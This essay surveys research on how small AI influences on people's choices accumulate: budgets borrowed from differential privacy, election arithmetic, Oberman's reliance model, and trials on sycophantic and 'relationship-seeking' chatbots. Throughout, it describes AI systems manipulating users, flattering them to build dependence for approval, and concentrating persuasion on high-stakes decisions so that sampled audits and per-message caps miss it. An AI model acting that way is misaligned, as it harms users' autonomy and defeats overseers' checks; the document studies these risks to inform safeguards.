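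In both cases the AI adds, on average, one B for every 100 decisions. If each B costs the person £10, the expected loss is £10 per 100 decisions, whether or not the person was predictable. This loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The slower square-root growth in the second case only describes how hard the influence is to notice in the person's record of choices.

### An existing form of such accounting

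Privacy researchers have long had to add up small effects in this way. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics about a group so that they reveal little about any one member. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, explains why it isn't enough to check each publication separately. An employer might receive regular counts of how many staff are getting prenatal care. No single count identifies anybody, but if the number goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is getting prenatal care.

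Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. The probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε, and "composition theorems" give the total limit for several publications. In the basic theorem, the values of ε add up, so k publications at ε each have a total of kε. If designers ignore very improbable results, the total grows roughly with the square root of k when ε is small. A method may also have a small probability δ of failing completely, and in the worst case the probability of at least one failure in k uses is 1 − (1 − δ)^k, the same formula as for the person who always chose A. Designers set a total "privacy budget" and divide it among the publications.

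NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a relatively mature technology that large companies and the US Census Bureau have used successfully. This shows that organisations can keep a budget for many small effects, but Steinke's theorems concern data, not advice. Privacy engineers also know the relevant probabilities exactly because they add the noise themselves, whereas nobody knows the probabilities of a person's choices that well.

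The total limit in bits grows in proportion to the number of uses, because mutual information is an average KL divergence. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses this to limit how much private information a language model's output can leak. By the same rule, an AI allowed 0.03 bits of influence per answer could have up to 3 bits of influence after 100 answers.

### Pushes in the same direction

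An AI may also influence the same choice repeatedly. Suppose someone spends several months deciding whether to leave a job, and each conversation with the AI changes the probability that they leave by 0.01. If all the shifts are in the same direction, 100 of them add up to 1, enough to take the person from certain to stay to certain to leave. If each shift is equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. At one conversation a day, shifts in the same direction add up to 1 in 100 days, while random shifts typically take 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

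Armstrong hoped for roughly this improvement. In *The limits of corrigibility*, he wrote that safeguards such as training an AI to inform people accurately could at best turn its manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process". That would reduce the total shift tenfold over 100 pushes and a hundredfold over 10,000. But removing the AI's goal may not make its pushes random. Wei Dai's well-meaning adviser, which gives some types of argument too much weight, would make the same mistake in every conversation.

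In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Jiang and Liu describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same interpretation until the user finds it harder to consider alternatives. Li and colleagues offer this as a scenario to investigate, not as evidence that it happens, and note that repetition can also help people learn. Their main argument is that finding nothing wrong with a sample of an AI's replies doesn't show that the AI is safe for sustained use.

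A cap stops this kind of drift only if the baseline is fixed. Suppose the cap is 0.01, and a man starts out certain to choose A. Each day, an AI raises the probability that he chooses B by 0.01. Against a fixed baseline, the AI breaks the cap on the second day, when the total shift reaches 0.02. If the baseline resets every morning to his current state, each day's shift is only 0.01, so the AI never exceeds the cap, even though he is certain to choose B after 100 days. Kanwal and Tran's constraint would prevent this if the designer keeps their separate baseline policy running from the beginning.

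A budget with a moving baseline can catch the drift only if it uses a suitable measure. In total variation distance, the daily shifts always add up to at least the distance between the start and the end. KL divergence doesn't have this property. Moving a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in one jump has a divergence of 1.76 nats. If the AI makes the same move in 80 steps of 0.01, each measured from the previous one, the divergences add up to about 0.022 nats, roughly the same as the single move from 0.6 to 0.7 in the job-offer example. Smaller steps would bring the total closer to zero. So although KL divergence handles rare options better than total variation distance, it is less suitable for a budget with a moving baseline.

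Early shifts can also determine which decisions a person faces later. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) applies a standard bound to this effect. Suppose each round of a long relationship is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, and each round counts γ times as much as the one before. If the AI never shifts a round by more than c, the person loses at most c/(1 − γ)². The square appears because a shift can happen in any round and affect all the rounds after it. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 100 rounds, the total at stake is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A cap of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, the entire amount at stake, so it gives no protection. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1% would take a cap of 0.0001. Oberman also constructs a case where any constant cap above zero eventually lets the AI bring the person into a bad situation that nobody can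 leave.

### A million voters

The same arithmetic applies when an AI influences many people once each. Suppose a million people vote between two candidates, each choosing independently with probability 0.5, and an AI raises every voter's probability of choosing the first candidate to 0.51. That candidate's expected vote is then 510,000 to 490,000, a lead of 20,000. The standard deviation of the lead is about 1,000, so the expected lead is about 20 standard deviations above a tie. Shifting each voter's probability by 0.01 therefore raises the candidate's probability of winning from 0.5 to almost 1.

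No single vote would reveal the AI's influence. If the AI had picked its candidate by coin toss, any one vote would carry only about 0.0003 bits of information about that choice, while the name of the winner would carry almost a full bit. A tenth of the influence, a shift of 0.1 percentage points, would still give the candidate an expected lead of two standard deviations and a 98% chance of winning, but even an experiment on the entire electorate would be too small to detect it reliably.

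This calculation is not a forecast. It assumes that everyone votes, everyone uses the same AI, and the race would otherwise be tied, which all tend to increase the AI's effect on the result. If one candidate already led by 30,000 votes, an AI that changed the margin by 20,000 would not change the winner.

The assumption that votes are independent matters most. Real votes move together because voters react to the same news and the same economy. Suppose these shared swings change every voter's probability of choosing the AI's candidate by about 2 percentage points in either direction. The correlation between any two votes is then only 0.0016, but the standard deviation of the lead rises from 1,000 to about 40,000 votes. The 20,000 votes that the AI adds to the lead are now half a standard deviation, and they raise its candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 69%. A win is far from certain,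 but the change in the chance of winning is still 19 times the change in each voter's probability.

Voters also influence one another, so a person the AI has persuaded may persuade others. Kanwal and Tran make the general point that when people's preferences develop together, designers cannot deal with each user separately.

An opposing influence of equal size would cancel the AI's effect on the expected result. But if votes were independent, the two influences would have to match almost exactly. If one AI pushed every voter by 1 point and a rival pushed them back by 0.9, the remaining 0.1 would still give the first AI's candidate a 98% chance of winning. With the common swings, that chance would be only about 52%. Competition between AI systems therefore helps most where outcomes are already unpredictable for other reasons. It would help little if the competing systems had learned the same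 leanings.

### Concentrating on the decisions that matter

An AI can change a group's decision by influencing only the few people who decide it, but a uniform cap treats equal shifts in any person's vote as equal. Suppose a council of nine has four members firmly for a proposal, four firmly against and one equally likely to vote either way. Shifting the undecided member's probability of voting for the proposal by 0.1 shifts its probability of passing by 0.1. Making one firm member 0.1 more likely to switch sides has half as much effect, because the switch changes the result only if the undecided member votes for the side the firm member left.

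The stakes of one person's decisions are just as uneven. Say a man makes 1,000 decisions a year with an AI, of which 990 have £5 at stake and ten have £10,000 at stake. If the AI shifted every decision against his interests by the full amount allowed under a cap of 0.1, he would lose up to £495 on the small decisions and £10,000 on the large ones. If it shifted only the ten large decisions, it could still do 95% of that damage, with an average shift of 0.001 across all 1,000. Checkers who tested 20 of the 1,000 decisions at random would have only about an 18% chance of including any of the ten.

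An AI could concentrate its persuasion on the decisions that matter most without planning to. A system that earns more when people make large purchases could learn in training to save its persuasion for those purchases. It would need to recognise which decisions matter. More capable systems should be better at that, so the same cap allows them more influence over outcomes.

EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), a submission on the risks of general-purpose AI, reproduces a definition of harmful manipulation that refers to distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

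### Limiting the total

Designers could weight shifts by their stakes, so that a shift of 0.01 in a £10,000 decision uses as much of the budget as a shift of 1 in a £100 decision. This removes the advantage of concentrating on large purchases. But it restricts advice most on decisions such as pensions and surgery, where people need it most, and someone has to assess the stakes beforehand. Money gives a rough scale for purchases, but it is much harder to foresee which council member will turn out to be undecided, and the AI may do so better than the people who set the weights.

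A limit could instead apply to the collective outcome. To keep an AI from changing either candidate's chance of winning by more than 1 percentage point, designers would have to hold the shift per voter to about 0.00125 points if votes are independent. Detecting a shift that small would take about 25 billion people per group. With the common swings, the limit would be about 0.05 points, and detecting a shift of that size would take 16 million people per group. Such a limit could also suppress the truth. If an AI accurately tells a million people that a candidate was convicted of fraud, it pushes them all in the same direction and may well change the outcome.

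Companies could also set one shared limit for all copies of a model. A cap of 0.01 per voter allows the copies to move 10,000 votes in the election above. A shared limit of 100 votes would reduce the average shift to 0.0001 and the favoured candidate's chance of winning to 58%, if votes are independent. The copies could still use the whole limit on the closest districts, so votes there would need to count more heavily towards it.

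To keep such a budget, the company would have to estimate the influence of every conversation and combine the estimates in a central record, which would seriously intrude on users' privacy. Once the copies had used up the budget, they would have to stop discussing the election, even with people who hadn't asked anything before. The company would also have to decide whether opposite shifts cancel out or add up. If they cancel out, the copies could polarise users without using any of the budget, but if they add up, even balanced advice would use some of it.

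Separate companies would still have separate budgets, and their limits could add up, as in differential privacy. Ten companies each limited to moving 100 votes could together move up to 1,000. No shared budget would cover people who download a model and run it on their own computers, because no company would have a record of their conversations.

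## How small influences grow over a long relationship

The calculations so far assume that a person is as easy to influence on the hundredth occasion as on the first. That may be wrong for someone who has used an AI for a year, found it mostly right and stopped checking what it tells them. The same reply could then shift their choices more than it did at the start, so an AI that was within a limit at first could later exceed it without behaving any differently.

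### Whose corrections count

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai argued about this in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*. Christiano thinks corrigibility has a "basin of attraction", meaning that a corrigible AI returns to good behaviour after a small lapse. The questions he would use to test the AI's intentions would also let him notice and correct such a lapse.

Dai asked which user the AI should answer to. If it is the original user, with the values they had at the start, Dai sees no basin of attraction, because once the AI has convinced the user of something false, nothing pushes it back towards what they used to believe. If it is the current user, the AI may well keep returning to what that person wants, but it can also change what they want, so the basin moves. These options have much the same drawbacks as the fixed and moving baselines discussed earlier.

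Christiano wanted the AI to change its user's values only in the way the current user wants, so that the user is no worse off than if they had reflected without it. Such an AI would be wary of irreversible commitments, as a careful person would. He also thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries have altered people's values, in ways they did not endorse, more than AI will.

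Dai worried that even small errors in an AI's understanding of how someone wants their values to change could compound over time. Many people have only a vague idea of the change they want, so the AI's own tendencies largely determine its direction. Christiano did not deny that this could happen, but he considered other problems more urgent.

The long-term effect of small errors depends on whether they are corrected, persist or compound. Suppose an adviser's mistakes move a person's values by 1 unit a week. If friends, experience and second thoughts undo 10% of the accumulated drift each week, it levels off at 10 units. If nothing undoes it, it reaches 52 units in a year. If the accumulated drift also grows by 5% a week, because a misled person gives the AI misleading corrections, it reaches about 233 units in a year. The disagreement is partly about which case is closest to the truth, which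 arguments about the AI's motives cannot settle.

### A model of growing reliance

In August 2026, Oberman published a mathematical model of one part of this problem, which is how much of an AI's advice a person follows. It leaves out changes in what the person wants. In each round, the person acts as the AI's message directs with probability r and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

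probability of an outcome = (1 − r) × its probability if the person acts alone + r × its probability if they follow the message.

The share r is the person's reliance and also the largest shift a message can cause in that round. The shift is r if the AI recommends something the person would never have done, and zero if it recommends what they would certainly have done anyway.

Reliance changes from one round to the next:

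new r = (1 − decay) × r + growth × (1 − r).

Growth measures how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and decay measures how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − r slows growth as less independent behaviour remains. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. After a year, the driver still wants to reach the same places but cannot work out the route alone.

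If both rates stay constant, reliance settles where growth and decay balance, at

growth / (growth + decay).

With growth of 0.01 and decay of 0.09, the long-run level of reliance is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. With both at 0.01, it is 0.5. The AI's messages build reliance equally strongly in both cases, but in the second the person recovers their independence more slowly. Each round, reliance moves 10% of the remaining distance to its long-run level in the first case and 2% in the second, so a short test would show little of the difference. Without decay, reliance approaches 1.

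To measure what the person loses, Oberman uses guaranteed value. This is the most value the person can be sure of by choosing well, even if the AI sends the worst possible messages. With γ again the weight of each round relative to the one before, it falls short of what the person could achieve alone by at most

r / (1 − γ)².

This is the earlier bound for a constant shift, with reliance r in place of the cap. It is useful only when r is below 1 − γ. If γ is 0.9, a reliance of 0.05 could lead to a loss of up to half the total at stake, and at a reliance of 0.1 the bound no longer rules out losing all of it.

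Guaranteed value can fall even when nothing bad happens. Suppose a person always chooses a worthwhile task over an easy alternative, and a kind AI always recommends the worthwhile task. The person's behaviour doesn't change, so the shift is zero. But if reliance is 0.4, the person can guarantee only 60% of the value they could secure alone, because the AI could start recommending the easy task. Oberman connects this with the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if somebody has arbitrary power over them, whether or not that person uses it.

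### When an adviser gains from building reliance

An AI might build reliance simply because its training rewards approval. Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an AI will question its answers less and rate the same answer higher. In each round, the AI can either give its most helpful answer or cultivate reliance with a message that is more engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. Cultivating reliance lowers approval in that round but raises it a little in every later round.

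Suppose that cultivating reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, and that each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round. If reliance doesn't fade, the AI gains 0.01 in every later round, which is worth 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds the initial loss only if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. With the same reward, the AI always gives its most helpful answer below that threshold and cultivates reliance above it.

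The AI doesn't cultivate reliance forever, because each further message adds less. With γ at 0.95, it cultivates for 64 rounds, until reliance reaches about 0.47, and then returns to its most helpful answers. An inspector who examined only the messages after that would find nothing wrong. As γ approaches 1, the level at which the AI stops approaches complete reliance. If reliance fades, the AI may have to keep cultivating it. In one case Oberman computed, with growth of 0.1, decay of 0.05 and γ of 0.9, the AI never stops, and reliance settles at two-thirds.

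### Checks, caps and resets

Suppose inspectors confirm before release that people follow only 5% of an AI's advice, and then check that no message shifts behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Every message passes this check, because a message can affect only the share of behaviour that follows it. If reliance later rises to 50%, a message that shifts behaviour by 50% still passes. Oberman proves that a certificate based on reliance at release cannot rule out a nearly total loss unless it also accounts for how long the relationship will last.

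Inspectors could instead cap the shift each message may cause at a fixed value, such as 0.05. They would then notice when the AI used its influence to change a choice, but not when it was building that influence. The AI can flatter someone and recommend what they already meant to do, which makes them rely on it more but produces a shift of zero.

A cap on reliance itself works better if somebody outside the conversation enforces it throughout. If reliance never exceeds 0.01 and γ is 0.95, the guaranteed value never falls more than 4 points (out of a possible 20) below what the person could achieve alone from their current situation. The AI still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap. The cap is also hard to enforce, because a designer can't dictate how much advice people follow. Limiting how many decisions the AI advises on might come close to capping reliance. Oberman adds that the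 people who enforce such a cap are likely to use AI themselves.

A periodic reset, which Oberman describes as wiping the AI's memory, returns reliance to a starting level. It removes the incentive to cultivate reliance if sessions are too short for the later gains to exceed the initial loss. Suppose the numbers are as above, with γ at 0.95, and reliance returns to zero after each session. In a session of 15 rounds, an AI that cultivates in the first round loses 0.1 and gains about 0.097 over the other 14, so it never cultivates. In a session of 16 rounds, the gain is about 0.102, so it does.

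The change is sharp but small, because in the 16-round session cultivating reliance benefits the AI only in the first round, and reliance reaches just 0.01. The threshold is more useful as a warning to designers that lengthening a session can give an AI a new incentive even if nobody changes its training. A reset doesn't limit how much reliance an AI can build within a session if it cultivates anyway. If each message closes 10% of the remaining gap to full reliance, reliance reaches 0.77 by the last of 15 rounds.

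Neither safeguard undoes the effects of an AI's past steering. If the AI keeps directing a person into the bad situation described earlier, which nobody can leave, and reliance stays at a cap of 0.05, the probability that they are in it passes one half after 14 rounds and reaches 92% after 50. Resetting reliance at that point gives the person back control over their choices but doesn't get them out. For example, someone who has sold their house on an AI's advice doesn't get it back when they stop trusting the AI.

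### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof that more reliance always leaves a person with less guaranteed value assumes that the AI can recommend anything the person could do, which is realistic for a chatbot. An AI with a short list of allowed answers could instead lose power as reliance grows. For example, an AI that can recommend only B, but earns approval when the person does A, earns less approval as the person relies on it more. The upper bound on the loss holds without this assumption.

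The model also assumes that when people don't follow the advice, they ignore it completely. Real people use advice to make their own plans. For example, a driver given an unusual route might infer that there is traffic ahead. Someone who reasons well from advice can guarantee themselves at least as good an outcome as the model allows, so the bound overstates their loss. The bound understates the loss for someone who reasons badly, because a misleading message can also distort the choices they think are their own.

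The AI has no incentive to cultivate reliance if approval doesn't rise with it, although reliance could still grow by accident. If cultivating reliance doesn't lower immediate approval, the incentive exists in any session of more than one round, so shorter sessions would hardly help. The model also leaves out the quality of the advice. If people stop listening after bad advice, an incompetent AI would have less influence than the model predicts, but people would still have little protection against one that was usually right and occasionally harmful.

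Oberman leaves changing preferences and fading skills for later work, and both could make the loss larger. If an AI changes what people want, they may stop pursuing their original goals even when they remain free to do so. If their unaided skill fades, they can do less without the AI, and neither a cap nor a reset restores that skill. Skill loss can also make the measured loss look smaller. If a driver could once find 90% of routes alone and can now find only 40%, the AI's help looks far more valuable when compared with the 40%, although the AI caused part of the decline.

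### Judgements that shift with practice

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the clearest experimental evidence that influence grows with use. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average happier or sadder. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although exactly half the groups were sadder. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

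New participants then each judged 300 groups of faces. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Other participants did the same with answers from people. In both cases, some participants received false information about whether the answers came from an AI or a person. The table shows how often participants chose "more sad" before seeing the AI's or other person's answer.

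| Source of the other answers | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI, described as AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI, described as a person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People, described as AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People, described as people | 51.5% on average | no significant trend |

Before interacting with the AI, participants had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The shift was therefore less than 1 percentage point in the first block and 11.5 points in the sixth and last. An inspector with a cap of 10 points would have passed this AI after the first block and failed it after the last. If the inspector had reset the baseline at the start of each block, the AI would have passed every time, because the shift per block averaged about 2 points.

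The bias appeared in answers that people gave before they saw the AI's view of the same faces. This conflicts with Oberman's assumption that advice doesn't change people's independent choices, and it makes the AI's influence larger than that assumption implies. The same kind of learning can also be useful. In a second task, where people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, practice with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while practice with a biased one made their estimates more biased. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but people thought the biased one had influenced them less.

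These were short sessions on tasks with little at stake, such as judging moving dots, where few people have firm views. They show that influence can grow with practice, but not that it would grow the same way over months of advice about work or relationships.

### Weeks of conversation

Trials lasting several weeks have had more mixed results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and apparently invested in the user, and compared five strengths, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions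 a month later.

On a 100-point scale, the friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People's sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues interpret these trends as people wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they found in 23% of participants. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern.

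The friendlier versions also raised a self-reported measure of reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, by only 2.7 points on average. The topic mattered more. In the first week, people who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 7 points higher than those who discussed politics, and in the fourth week they scored 10 points higher. This growing gap is perhaps the closest match to Oberman's recursion, although the ratings do not measure what share of people's behaviour followed the advice.

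A second trial found an early effect on users that persisted but grew little. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than for users of the neutral AI.

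As the weeks passed, people felt more understood by both the sycophantic and neutral AIs, but no other measure taken after each conversation increased. People intended to follow the sycophantic AI's advice more from the start, and that intention did not grow. In the five-week experiment that preceded *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), social and emotional use of an AI likewise increased attachment, but self-reported dependency did not measurably rise.

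An early effect that levels off is compatible with Oberman's recursion. If reliance settles quickly at a level well below 1, decay must be fairly fast, so reliance should also fade soon after people stop using the AI, which would be reassuring. But three to five weeks may be too short to detect a slower process, and none of these trials measured how the share of advice that people follow grows and decays.

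### Approval and memory

The evidence on approval is less reassuring, because people seem to like some attachment-building messages from the start. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. In the four-week trial, moderately friendly versions were the most engaging and produced the most attachment. If cultivating reliance raises immediate approval instead of lowering it, Oberman's threshold between 15 and 16 rounds disappears, and an AI has a reason to cultivate reliance even in very short sessions.

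Kirk and colleagues' results also complicate the role of patience. In the model, an AI cultivates reliance because this should bring more approval later, but in the trial, friendliness had its largest advantage at the start and lost most of it over four weeks. Training on ratings of single conversations might therefore encourage friendliness more than training on ratings over a month would. Rewarding return visits could have a different effect, since people who had used the friendlier versions said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

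Memory resets seem to be less effective in practice than in the model, because the user still remembers earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues deleted the chat history after every conversation, and people still felt more understood over time. Kirk and colleagues gave some versions of the AI access to earlier conversations but not others. Participants noticed the difference, but it had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable they found the AI. A designer who wants resets to work may need to arrange breaks in which people make decisions without the AI.

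### Patterns in real conversations

Experiments exclude many of the people most at risk, so records of ordinary use usefully supplement them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could lead people to believe falsehoods, hand over their moral judgements to the AI or let it make decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

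Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Less severe risks were more common on personal subjects, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.018% of conversations, people had acted in ways they seemed to regard as untrue to themselves, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. This is probably an underestimate, because few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

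Some of these conversations did escalate. When beliefs were at risk, the AI typically confirmed a suspicion, the user built a larger theory on that confirmation, and the AI confirmed the theory too. But when people asked the AI for moral verdicts or told it to decide for them, they usually kept coming back with new decisions that were no more important than the earlier ones.

Sharma and colleagues saw only single transcripts, so they could not follow users across conversations. In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect changes in the model, in who gave ratings or in how much people trusted AI. Users also rated the risky conversations more positively than average. This is consistent with reliance on an AI leading users to approve of it, but people who already agreed with the AI might have rated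 it highly anyway.

The researchers also describe how effects can compound without growing reliance. Someone may act on a false belief, for example by leaving a partner the AI wrongly called manipulative, and then make later decisions in the resulting situation. Those decisions may be sensible given the circumstances, even though the person would not have chosen those circumstances without the false belief.

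### Drift in what people want

Repeated use can also change people's preferences, including their preference for AI itself. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a friendlier version for four weeks rated their intention to seek AI companionship about 6 points higher than those who used a colder version. People who had only one conversation showed no significant difference a month later. Repeated use of the friendlier versions also raised belief that AI systems are really conscious by about 5 points, while a single conversation did not. A test limited to one conversation would have missed both changes.

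People's preference for AI can begin to shift sooner. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. The sycophantic AI in the three-week trial also left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral AI did (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They spent no less time with other people, which suggests that their standards had changed more than their habits.

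To estimate an AI's part in preference drift, researchers need to know how much people's preferences change without it. For *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems keep up with users' changing preferences, 160 people rated their everyday preferences seven times over 13 weeks. About 17.5% of the events in their lives changed their preferences. At that rate, someone who experiences six such events has roughly a two-thirds chance of at least one change. An inspector who only compared users' preferences before and after three months would therefore attribute many changes caused by ordinary events to the AI.

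Other preferences seem stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% said it still represented their views. This is some evidence against rapid drift, but people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and someone whose view has changed gradually may not notice.

### Resistance

People can also limit an influence by using its source less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a person whose opinion depends on their original view, their friends' opinions and what a recommender system shows them. The person clicks less often each time they find their opinion has moved too far from where it began, whereas earlier models assumed that recommendations always had an effect. If the recommendations and the friends' opinions are far enough from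 the original view, the probability of clicking falls to zero and the recommender's direct influence ends.

Suppose a person in the model has no friends, starts with an opinion of 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and sees only content at 1. Each new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion (0.5), their latest opinion (0.3) and the content (0.2). If they always click, their opinion settles at about 0.29. If they then stop clicking, it falls to 0.11 after one step and 0.04 after two. This quick recovery depends on the assumption that people are drawn back to their original views. In a network, friends who keep clicking can also pass on the recommender's influence to someone who has stopped.

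People in the experiments also showed signs of resistance. The most intensely friendly AI in the four-week trial was less engaging than the moderate version and produced less attachment, perhaps because its displays of emotion put people off. Such resistance protects people less from a moderately friendly AI than from an intensely friendly one, and according to Kirk and colleagues, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of friendliness that produced the most attachment.

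The strategy of clicking less also requires people to remember their earlier views and notice that they have changed. The participants who practised with the biased dot-counting algorithm underestimated its effect even though they had made their original judgements only minutes earlier, in the same session.
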